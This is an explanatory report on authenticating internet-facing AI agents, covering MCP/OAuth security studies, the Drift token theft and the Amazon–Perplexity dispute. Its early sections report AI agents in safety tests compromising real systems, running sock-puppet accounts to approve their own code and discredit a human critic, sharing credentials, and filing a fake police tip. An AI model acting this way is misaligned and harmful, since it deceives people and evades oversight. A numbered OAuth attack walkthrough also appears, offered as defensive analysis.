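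Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in an earlier group of incidents, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments as intended would have prevented those incidents, but adds that Claude should behave properly when other protections fail. Alder can't isolate its purchasing agent, because the agent's job is to deal with other companies. Alder can use ordinary software to end a booking session after a few refusals and call an employee, though this will interrupt some honest bookings.

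### One agent with several accounts

The AISI incident also shows that an account is weak evidence of who is using it. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that one of the agent's invented users claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and another thanked the reviewer. When a student warned the project about the code, the agent used a separate account to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Requiring approval from two accounts would not have guaranteed a second opinion, because the agent could have controlled both.

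Several agents can also share one account. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one agent published its login details so that other agents running the same test could use them. AISI found that later agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left.

If Birch allows ten bookings per account, a caller with *k* accounts can make 10*k* bookings. Closing one account may leave the caller active under another. Birch can avoid much of this problem by identifying the company behind the agents, such as Alder, and applying its limits to all of that company's agents together. For an important approval, Birch should require two people or organisations that it has identified independently.

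Keeping keys out of the agent's reach, as Zhu and Wang's broker does, would prevent an agent from publishing its own login, but the agent could still pass on requests for others. Stricter identification would also exclude people who have nobody to vouch for them. A software project that accepted comments only from accounts that someone had vouched for might have missed the student's warning.

### Don't employees improvise too?

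Human employees also find ways around rules. A clerk may borrow a colleague's password when a system refuses a booking, or send a contract to someone posing as the boss. Employers can't list every action in advance either, so they give staff fairly broad permissions and rely on approvals, divided duties and audits. This might suggest that the same approach is enough for agents.

The comparison holds for many of the defences. Ordinary code review, with help from a suspicious outsider, stopped the attack in AISI's test, and AISI still recommends standard security practice. It also warns that in several cases the defences only narrowly succeeded and depended on people being alert.

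Shajari argues that employers can tolerate broad permissions because staff have other reasons to hold back, such as professional judgement and the fear of losing their jobs. Companies can turn divided duties and supervision into software checks, but an agent has no career to protect. The law may not cover agents either. Pennsylvania forbids knowingly false reports to the police, but Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the law refers to "a person". These differences between staff and agents matter less if the company that runs the agent pays for the damage, because the company then has a reason to restrain it.

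The comparison with a clerk is weaker still because an agent can make attempts faster. Suppose each way around a refusal has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. A clerk who tries three has about a 6% chance of success (1 − 0.98³), while an agent that tries 200 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). A control that is good enough for a clerk may therefore fail against an agent unless something limits the number of attempts. The Decoder reports that the most serious sequence in AISI's test lasted 34.5 hours, which is longer than most clerks would keep trying.

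Alder's 40 copies also share a model and instructions, so a trick that fools one may fool the rest, whereas 40 clerks have different habits and the next one might spot the trick and report it. If all 40 copies reached a situation in which the model misbehaves 83% of the time, as Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's replays, about 33 would misbehave.

Copying also has advantages. Alder can test its agent's response to the same refusal a thousand times before using it, and can replace all 40 copies in an afternoon if one goes wrong. The trials are informative only if the agent behaves the same way in real work, and AISI could not determine when its agents believed they were still in a test.

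## How well are internet-facing agent services protected in practice?

Most evidence on deployed services is about MCP servers, because thousands of them are on the public internet, compared with a few hundred known A2A agent cards. This evidence matters to Alder even if Birch takes bookings over A2A, because Birch's agent may get its customer records through an MCP server.

### What did a scan of 7,973 servers find?

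For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched FOFA and Shodan, two databases of systems connected to the internet, for signs of MCP. They sent the message that opens an MCP connection to 28,715 candidate addresses and kept the 7,973 that answered properly. All but one of a random sample of 100 were MCP servers.

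They then recorded what each server requires before a client can use its tools:

- 3,233 servers (40.55%) require nothing.
- 2,312 (29%) require a fixed key or token.
- 2,428 (30.45%) use OAuth.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, so the first figure doesn't mean that 40% of servers leak secrets. The paper doesn't give the size of that selection. One server, a company's customer database meant for internal use, let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

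The many demonstration servers are probably a result of how people build MCP servers. Padilla's *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, where a login is unnecessary, and that the usual one-line command still creates a server without one. Hosting platforms then give the server a public address. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet*, an April 2026 scan, found that 42.6% of services had exactly the same set of tools as at least one other service, which suggests that people copied templates. Sixty-nine services were called "weather". Some open servers may also be decoys for catching attackers, such as a supposed company server that offered fake API keys on 18 hosts.

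### Why did every tested OAuth server have a flaw?

Zhou and colleagues could test only 119 of the 2,428 OAuth servers, and all 119 had at least one flaw. They started with the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself, because registering with the others by hand would have taken too long. They then removed duplicates, servers that didn't work and 316 protected by strict company access controls. Other OAuth servers may be more secure, since this selection favoured open registration and left out many servers with extra protection.

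The table lists the nine types of flaw by the check that was missing.

| What the server failed to check or do | What an attacker could do | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict where a newly registered client may receive login codes | Register a client that sends codes to the attacker | 114 |
| Insist on a one-time secret (PKCE) for each login | Exchange an intercepted code for a token | 81 |
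| Show the user where the code will go | Hide an unfamiliar destination | 72 |
| Compare the destination with the registered one | Substitute another destination | 28 |
| Confirm that the client identifier is registered | Pose as a familiar application | 12 |
| Use PKCE when logging in to a further service | Exploit the weaker second login | 12 |
| Protect a destination stored inside the request | Change it and divert the code | 7 |
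| Cancel a code after its first use | Use the code again | 6 |
| Tie each reply to the login that caused it | Connect a user to a login the attacker started | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, but Zhou and colleagues give a total of 325 and don't explain the difference. The gap is too small to affect first place, but it could change the order of some lower rows.

Suppose Birch also takes bookings through an MCP server with the most common flaw. An attack on Alder could go like this:

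1. The attacker registers a client called "Alder purchasing" with Birch's authorisation server and gives attacker.example as the destination for login codes.
2. The server issues a valid client identifier.
3. The attacker sends a clerk at Alder a login link that contains this identifier.
4. The clerk sees Birch's real login page, logs in and approves the request.
5. Birch's server sends the code to attacker.example, and the attacker exchanges it for a token that can make bookings on Alder's account.

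The attack fails if the clerk ignores the link or refuses the request. A consent page that displayed attacker.example would give the clerk a chance to notice the attack.

Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) protects against a different theft, in which somebody intercepts only the code. The client generates a secret for each login and first sends only a hash of it. To exchange the code for a token, the client must supply the secret itself, which the thief doesn't have. The 81 flawed servers either accepted logins without a hash or let the client send the unhashed secret instead. PKCE wouldn't stop the registration attack, because the attacker starts that login and already knows the secret.

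Of the 119 servers, 81 also used OAuth to reach an outside service on the user's behalf, which adds more places for a mistake. One of them, which managed software projects and databases, stored the destination of the authorization code in text that passed through the user's browser. An attacker could edit that text, and the server would send the code to the new address. Zhou and colleagues recommend keeping the destination in the server's own records and sending only a random reference through the browser.

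They used their own accounts and stopped before taking over anyone else's. The study therefore shows that checks were missing, but not how often attackers exploit the flaws. It led to nine entries in the public CVE list of software vulnerabilities. Ordinary websites are not much better protected. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 OAuth identity providers, 97 of which left at least one known threat unaddressed.

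### How quickly do servers disappear?

Padilla scanned for MCP servers four times in July 2026, using 11 sources, including public certificate records, software package lists and MCP directories. The scans confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers. After removing duplicates, Padilla had about 640 servers and could fully test 414 of them.

Of the 464 servers in the scan of 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were missing from the scan of 24 July, which also found 25 servers that weren't in the first. A directory that had copied the 21 July list would have been sending clients to many dead addresses three days later.

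The true turnover is probably lower. A server counted as missing if it was restarting or slow to respond, or if its owner had just added a login. The jump from 140 to 464 servers in the preceding three days shows that the scans varied in how much they found. Padilla did not report a fifth scan, which could have shown how many of the missing servers came back. The list probably mixed short-lived experiments with stable services, so the losses would likely slow over time. If they continued at the same rate, fewer than 1% of the servers would remain after a month.

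Even so, the figure gives a rough worst case for directories. A loss of 41.6% in three days is about 16% a day. If new servers replace the lost ones, a directory that checks each entry weekly would have nearly 40% dead entries at any moment. With the 24-hour expiry Jimenez proposes, about 8% would be dead.

An address that no longer works wastes a little of Alder's time, but one that someone else has taken over is more dangerous. Many MCP servers have names under a hosting company's domain. If Birch gave up such a name and the company let another customer take it, Alder's saved address would lead to that customer's server, which would have a valid certificate for the name. Alder's agent should therefore check a signature from Birch as well as the address, and Birch should use its own domain.

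Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared. One server had a tool that would fetch any web address, including an internal one from which cloud programs get their credentials. The server was a confused deputy, because a stranger could use its position inside the network to reach that address. Padilla inferred this from a response time of 11.9 seconds instead of the usual 0.3, which suggests that the server tried the address, but not that it received any credentials. Padilla worked alone and calls for others to repeat the study.

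### Why do the studies count different numbers of servers?

Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 servers, and Padilla found about 640. Censys found 12,520 on 28 April 2026 and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Its scan had started only on 24 April, so much of that increase probably came from wider scanning.

The studies also counted different things. Zhou and colleagues counted each combination of IP address and port once. Censys counted services, and a single IP address could host up to 177 of them. Padilla counted web addresses and confirmed only servers that completed the opening exchange without credentials. All three missed servers inside private networks.

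Padilla's sample excluded servers that demand a login at the start, which also explains why 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the study by Zhou and colleagues. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key when a client tries to use a tool. In the scan of 21 July, 106 of the 464 servers (23%) let clients use tools with no credentials. The 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues is the better estimate for public servers, but neither figure applies to the services that companies rely on most. Censys identified only 12 logistics and shipping services, so the studies contain very little direct evidence about firms like Birch.

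### The theft of Drift's tokens

A provider that stores access to its customers' systems can endanger all of those systems at once, unlike an open server, which mainly endangers its own data. Drift, owned by the software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept client records and support requests. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections, so it could keep using a customer's account without anyone logging in again.

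According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. The intruder later entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruder used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. The tokens were genuine, so the intruder didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's software. The intruder also used other stolen tokens to get into a very small number of Google email accounts.

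Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the Salesloft Drift attack. Not all of them lost data. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that nearly 40 companies had publicly said the attack involved them.

Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a timeline of its own breach. The intruder logged in on 12 August and spent several days learning how the support system worked. On 17 August, they copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export job. Customers had pasted secrets into some of those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

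Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. That day's notice asked customers to reconnect Drift but, as Krebs on Security (2025) notes, didn't say that anyone had stolen tokens. Cloudflare didn't learn until 23 August that the theft affected it. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with API keys, which Salesloft couldn't cancel centrally, so those customers had to revoke the keys themselves. Salesloft took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September while it secured the system.

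The outcome for two other customers depended largely on their own precautions. Zscaler, a security company, had stopped using Drift in July, but its token was still active and not due for retirement until the end of August, and the intruder used it to take customer data. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from approved network addresses, and Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that this rule blocked the intruder's attempt.

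Standing access created the danger in the Drift theft. Drift's AI model played no part, and a conventional chat program with the same tokens would have been just as exposed. Birch would create the same risk if its agent kept permanent tokens for the document services of 700 customers. If the agent instead used a separate token for each shipment, and each token expired when the job ended, a thief could read only the documents for current shipments.

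### Which failures would better standards fix?

Developers could fix most of the OAuth flaws by following existing rules. MCP has required clients to use PKCE since March 2025, and servers are free to refuse logins without it and to show users where an authorization code will go. Zhou and colleagues partly blame the speed of change. In about a year, MCP went from no authentication requirement to a full OAuth framework, and many developers seem to have built only enough to make the connection work. The researchers want the specification to require more of the checks. Padilla wants the official toolkits to turn OAuth on by default for servers on a network, which would probably help more because it would also reach developers who never read the specification.

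Open registration is partly a design fault, and client metadata documents are already its chosen replacement in MCP. These would stop the attacker from using an identifier under alder.example, but not one under a look-alike domain. Servers may be slow to switch, since Model Context Protocol (2026) keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. The July 2026 revision also has clients check which authorisation server sent a login reply, so that they don't send one server's code to another. However, it only recommends that servers include their name in the reply, so clients can't make this check when a server leaves its name out.

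A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes stolen tokens harder to use by tying each token to a private key that the client must use with every request. Okta's security chief, whose company sells products that support DPoP, told CyberScoop that it could have prevented the central problem in the Drift attack. That depends on where Drift would have kept the keys, because an intruder inside its cloud systems might have stolen or used them too. Restricting network addresses did work, but Okta says that many services don't offer this option and that setting it up takes a lot of effort.

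Okta also argues for a common way to revoke tokens and share warnings between companies. This would have helped with the API keys that customers had to cancel one by one, but it would not have prevented the theft of Cloudflare's support cases. The intruder copied them three days before Salesloft announced the problem and revoked the Salesforce tokens on 20 August. Earlier detection would have helped more, and the intruder could have been detected in the five days between the first login and the export. A prompt warning on 20 August would still have given Cloudflare three more days to replace its customers' exposed keys.

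Cancelling Zscaler's unused token and ending the storage of secrets in support cases required no new standard. Publicity alone doesn't seem to have been enough to change such habits. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that, from late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that connects to Salesforce, and used them against an undisclosed number of its customers.

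## Who may admit an agent: its user, the service or the state?

Birch is willing to take orders from Alder's agent, but some services prefer to keep other companies' agents out, even when the agent works for a customer with a valid account. The retailer Amazon has had two public disputes over this, one of them in court. In both, the agent visited with the customer's agreement but without Amazon's.

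### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Comet has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Judge Milan Smith explains how the Assistant works in the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026). The browser runs on the user's computer. When the user asks for an item from Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next.

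Amazon says it warned Perplexity's executives at least five times between November 2024 and October 2025 that their agents must not enter its store covertly, according to Press Gazette's *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity*. Amazon's *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter from its lawyers dated 31 October, accused Perplexity of breaking the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Amazon sued in November.

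In March 2026 a district judge issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court suspended the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026) and cancelled it on 4 August.

The Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, so the court first had to decide who had accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity argued that the user had, since Perplexity's own computers never contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts autonomously on directions from Perplexity's servers.

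The court sided with Perplexity. It held that the user accesses Amazon, using the Assistant as a tool. For the technical facts, it quoted *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (McSherry, Noble and Crocker, 2026), which explains that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary customers criminally liable for helping the agent gain access. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not choose the best price.

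But the court did not decide whether a user's consent is enough. Amazon had to show both that Perplexity accessed its computers and that Perplexity lacked authorisation, and the judges ruled only on the first point. In 2016 the same court had held the company Power Ventures liable for sending messages through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had agreed to the messages. Smith distinguishes that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed access without discussing it. If a later court finds that an agent's maker did access a site, the user's consent may not protect the maker.

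The result therefore depends partly on how the software works, since the same agent running on Perplexity's servers would contact Amazon directly. Smith leaves open what would happen if the facts or the kind of claim were different, and adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The appeals court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the appeals court that information from Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

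At a hearing on 20 November, the district judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December the judge had narrowed the lawsuit but let the claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling may not protect Comet on those devices if it relies more on Perplexity's servers there. The case has not gone to trial.

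### Why did Amazon block Muse?

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, send emails and fill in forms. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from Muse, but Meta declined. On 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse's users a message saying that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's Conditions of Use.

Amazon objects that Meta never told it Muse would visit, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse seems to capture and store customers' credentials. According to Constantin, Amazon also complains that agents bypass the personal recommendations on its pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said that passwords go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that Muse asks users to confirm sensitive actions and that a second agent, Sentinel, approves whatever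 Muse sends online.

Muse also runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. If Meta hosts that machine, Muse contacts Amazon from Meta's computers, which would make it harder for Meta to use the argument that won Perplexity's appeal.

Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly fair. A delivery app puts its own storefront between the restaurant and the diner, whereas Meta's Muse uses the customer's existing account, much as a personal assistant would. But a personal assistant works for one employer, while Meta can change how Muse behaves for all its users at once. Amazon therefore has more reason to want an arrangement with Meta than with a customer's personal assistant.

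Amazon's own tool, Buy for Me, shops on other companies' sites. Amazon says the tool identifies itself and lets brands opt out. That makes it more open than Muse, but it can still include brands that never agreed. Amazon's complaint that Meta never asked permission would be more convincing if Buy for Me required permission too.

The rule Amazon enforces is in its contract with the shopper. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (2026) points out that Meta isn't a party to that contract. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use Muse, but it would lose their business. So far it has relied on blocking, which works only while it can recognise the agent.

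### From a text label to a signature

Websites usually recognise software by its user-agent string, a line of text describing the software that it sends with each request. Perplexity decided not to identify the Assistant this way, and Amazon alleges that Comet posed as Google's Chrome browser. Meta lists no string for Muse, and told users that Muse's browsing would appear as their own activity.

A site can't use robots.txt to single out an agent that has no label. On 22 September Amazon used its file to ask 99 named agents to stay off the whole site, including Google's shopping agent and three of Meta's crawlers, but it had no name to list for Muse. Software can also ignore the file. Amazon's terms require a line of text, according to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, but software can leave that line out as easily as copy it.

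Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a digital signature. Engineers at Cloudflare and Google wrote the main draft, and an IETF working group took up the subject in 2025. If Alder's agent used it to visit Birch's website, the process would be:

1. Alder generates a key pair and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed path on alder.example.
2. For each request, the agent's software signs the name of the site it is visiting, the signature's start and expiry times, and an identifier for the key.
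3. It attaches the signature and the location of Alder's key file to the request.
4. Birch's server downloads the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature and the times.
5. Birch applies whatever rule it has for alder.example. It might admit the agent, limit its requests or refuse it.

The signature covers the site's name, so Cedar couldn't reuse a request it received from Alder's agent to pose as Alder at Birch. But someone who intercepted a request to Birch could resend it there until it expired. Birch can prevent this if each signature also covers a random number and Birch rejects any number it has seen before.

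A valid signature shows which domain's key the software used. Birch can't tell from it which clerk sent the agent or how much the agent may spend. For a consumer product such as Muse, Meta would probably sign for all its users, so Amazon would learn that the visitor was Muse but not whether the customer had approved the purchase.

Unlike a text label, Web Bot Auth would stop a stranger from posing as Muse. But it wouldn't expose Muse if Meta chose not to sign its requests, because an unsigned request could also come from a person using an ordinary browser. Amazon would then have to recognise the agent from its traffic patterns, a method that Infosecurity Magazine calls expensive and brittle.

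An operator that expects services to refuse its agent has a reason not to sign the agent's requests, just as Perplexity had a reason not to label the Assistant. Signing will therefore spread mainly where it brings benefits, such as higher request limits or fewer CAPTCHAs. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, so at least one large developer found it worthwhile.

### What do services gain from identifying agents?

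Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason. If an agent exceeds its budget, buys something its user had ruled out or reveals confidential information, somebody has to establish which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did, and a log that names only the clerk doesn't record enough to do so.

To settle part of this question in advance, the American Arbitration Association, which handles commercial disputes, is introducing the Legal Context Protocol with a coalition that includes Google and IBM, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. A service would publish its terms, the governing law and how disputes will be resolved in a form that agents can find and check. This would help a buyer and seller who are both willing to deal, but it wouldn't make Amazon accept an agent it doesn't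 want.

A second reason is security, since a service that can recognise an agent can refuse a known bad one and ask a person to confirm an unusual order. A third is load, since a clerk might ask Birch for a price once, while an agent could ask every hour. If 100 customers' agents did so, Birch would have to answer 2,400 requests a day, most of which would never lead to an order.

Publishers also have a commercial reason. Digital Content Next, a trade group, told the court in the Perplexity case that advertisers pay for human readers, and that publishers can't measure their audience if agents look like subscribers. It cited Salon, which lost an advertiser worried about the number of non-human visitors. For this purpose, a publisher needs to know only that a visitor is an agent, not whose it is.

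### What can identification cost users?

People leave traces when they browse, but an agent's requests can reveal much more. Flanagan imagines somebody who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a certain price and fits around a job interview they are keeping from their employer. An airline that saw only page visits would learn little of this, but if the agent used the same identifier with the airline, the clinic and the recruiter, they could piece most of it together.

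Identification can also make it easier to shut out rivals. Once every agent signs its requests, a large shop could exclude all competing agents with one rule and cite security as the reason. Perplexity says Amazon sued because agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising, The Indian Express reports in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Amazon sells advertising and runs its own shopping agents, so it has a commercial reason to refuse others. Its security concerns may still be valid, and the court did not need to decide which motive was stronger.

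Smaller developers would probably suffer most. Meta is already in talks with Amazon, but a two-person company can't negotiate with thousands of shops, and a shop that has never heard of it may refuse its agent by default. If shops did this, people who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate would lose help they need.

### Can an agent prove its authority without naming its user?

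Flanagan thinks it sometimes can. A bank or identity provider that the railway trusts could sign a delegation token that allows the agent to spend €80 on a train ticket before Friday. *x401*, a protocol from the identity company Proof, does part of this. According to Biometric Update, it lets a service request evidence of facts about the person behind an agent, such as age, membership or authority to sign for a company.

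The railway may still want to recognise a returning customer. OpenID Connect allows an identity provider to give each service a different identifier for the same person. One way to compute it uses HMAC, the keyed function behind macaroons:

identifier at service *s* = HMAC(*K*, user and *s*)

Only the identity provider has the key *K*. The railway sees the same value on every visit and can block it after misuse. The clinic sees a different value, so the two can't match their records by comparing identifiers. They could still match them if the person gave both the same phone number or payment card. The identity provider can link all of the person's identifiers.

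Privacy Pass, a set of internet standards from 2024, can hide more. The user's software disguises a random token before the issuer signs it, then removes the disguise, and the signature stays valid. The railway can check that the issuer signed the token, but neither the railway nor the issuer can tell from the token which user received it. If the issuer gives each person 100 tokens a day, that person's agents can make at most 100 requests a day in total, however many copies are running.

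Such tokens would deal with load, because the railway only needs to limit requests per person. They would deal with security less well, since the railway could reject a spent token but couldn't block the person who had misused it. Liability is harder still, because somebody has to be able to find the user after a serious loss. The issuer must therefore keep a record and disclose it under agreed conditions, such as a court order. The issuer could also misuse this record, or someone could steal it.

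Many transactions identify the user anyway. Amazon needs a name and address to deliver a parcel, and Birch needs to know whom to invoice. A sensible compromise would be for Alder to ask for prices anonymously, name itself when it places an order, and keep the clerk's name in its own records, disclosing it only if there is a dispute.

None of this would stop a service from excluding rivals, because it could still refuse a particular issuer's tokens or demand that agents name their maker. Preventing that would take an enforced rule that large services must admit any agent that meets published conditions on security and load. Amazon could object that such a rule takes away a shop's freedom to choose its business partners, but that objection is weaker for a shop that many sellers and customers can't easily avoid than for a small one.

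### What should a grant of authority record?

The Perplexity ruling treats an agent as a tool, so any authority it has must come from a person or an organisation. Governments already keep some of the records that would show this authority. Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank set out three relevant legal ideas in a webinar on 11 November 2026, organised with the UN's International Telecommunication Union (ITU). *Representation* is the basis on which one party may act for another, a *mandate* is a defined grant of authority, and *delegation* is possible only where the mandate allows it.

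Eichholtzer wants every grant to record the same set of facts, as Biometric Update reports. The table fills them in for Alder's shipment.

| What the grant should record | Alder's shipment |
|---|---|
| Principal, the party the agent acts for | Alder |
| Grantor, who gave the authority | The purchasing manager |
| Actor, who will use it | The purchasing agent |
| Permitted acts and their limits | Book shipment 4471 for at most €2,000 |
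| Individual or joint action | The agent may book alone |
| Validity and status | Valid until Friday, not withdrawn |
| Further delegation | Customs work only |

The first two rows are separate because the manager can't give the agent authority that the manager lacks. Birch would need evidence that this manager may commit Alder's money, the kind of proof Eichholtzer rated weak. The row on joint action matters because some companies require two people to sign a large contract. An OAuth token with the scope "book" would leave out most of the information in this table.

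Birch could check such a grant in three ways. It could keep the record itself, which suits regular customers. It could query an official source, as online services in Finland do when they ask the government's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations service whether someone may act for another person or a company. Or it could accept a signed document, such as a verifiable credential, which it can check without connecting to the issuer. The official source gives the most current answer, but its operator can see who is dealing with whom. A signed document avoids this, though Birch might not learn at once that Alder has withdrawn it.

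The World Bank also recommends that agents never use a citizen's own login and that services keep a register of trusted agents. A register would make fake agents easier to reject. But like a shared directory, it would also let its operator exclude other agents, so developers would need published criteria and a way to appeal.

### Which public measures are in force?

Some governments already run their own agents to handle official business. Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov renews trade licences before they expire, and people in Ukraine can request an income certificate by chatting with Diia.AI. Singapore has tested an agent that helped people fill in a mock application for social assistance. Admitting an agent that belongs to someone else is harder, and most public work on it is still at the planning stage.

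| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it would mean for Birch |
|---|---|---|
| US appeals court ruling on Comet | In force, while the lawsuit continues | A US service may find it harder to use anti-hacking law against an agent's maker, but can still use its terms |
| Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations | In operation | Finnish online services can check who may represent a company |
| ITU focus group on identity for people and agents | At work since July 2026 | No obligations |
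| NIST's project on agent identity | Proposed in a concept paper | No obligations, and the first phase leaves out unfamiliar outside agents |
| China's standard for connecting agents | Announced, with unclear legal force | Possibly a common format for dealing with Chinese agents |
| Estonia's digital identities for agents | Planned | Nothing yet |

The ITU launched its group on 9 July with the support of 54 governments. The group can't issue standards, but it passes its reports to bodies that can, including the ITU committee responsible for X.509, the certificate format that secure websites use. It planned its first in-person meeting for 30 November in Paris and has scheduled more for January and May 2027, so a standard probably won't be finished soon.

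China's plan appears to be the most ambitious. Biometric Update, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a single framework for managing the identities of all AI agents, with seven sub-standards that companies could build into their products. It calls the framework both a plan and China's first national standard on connecting agents, so it is unclear from the article whether the framework has taken effect. Chinese national standards can be voluntary, which would give companies a shared format, or mandatory, which could let the state decide which agents may operate at all. For Estonia, the same article mentions only a plan to give agents digital identities.

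NIST doesn't regulate private companies, so Birch would have to follow its eventual guidance only if a customer or another authority required it. The charter of the IETF's DAWN group leaves out methods for evaluating trust, so the group's work won't determine which agents a service should admit.

Eichholtzer advises governments not to wait for the standards. Most already have an identity system, a business register and rules on representation. They could decide who issues and withdraws authority, then test one kind of transaction, from granting the authority to withdrawing it. A customs declaration would be a good candidate, because the record would have to name Alder, Birch and Cedar, and the customs office could refuse any filing that left one out.
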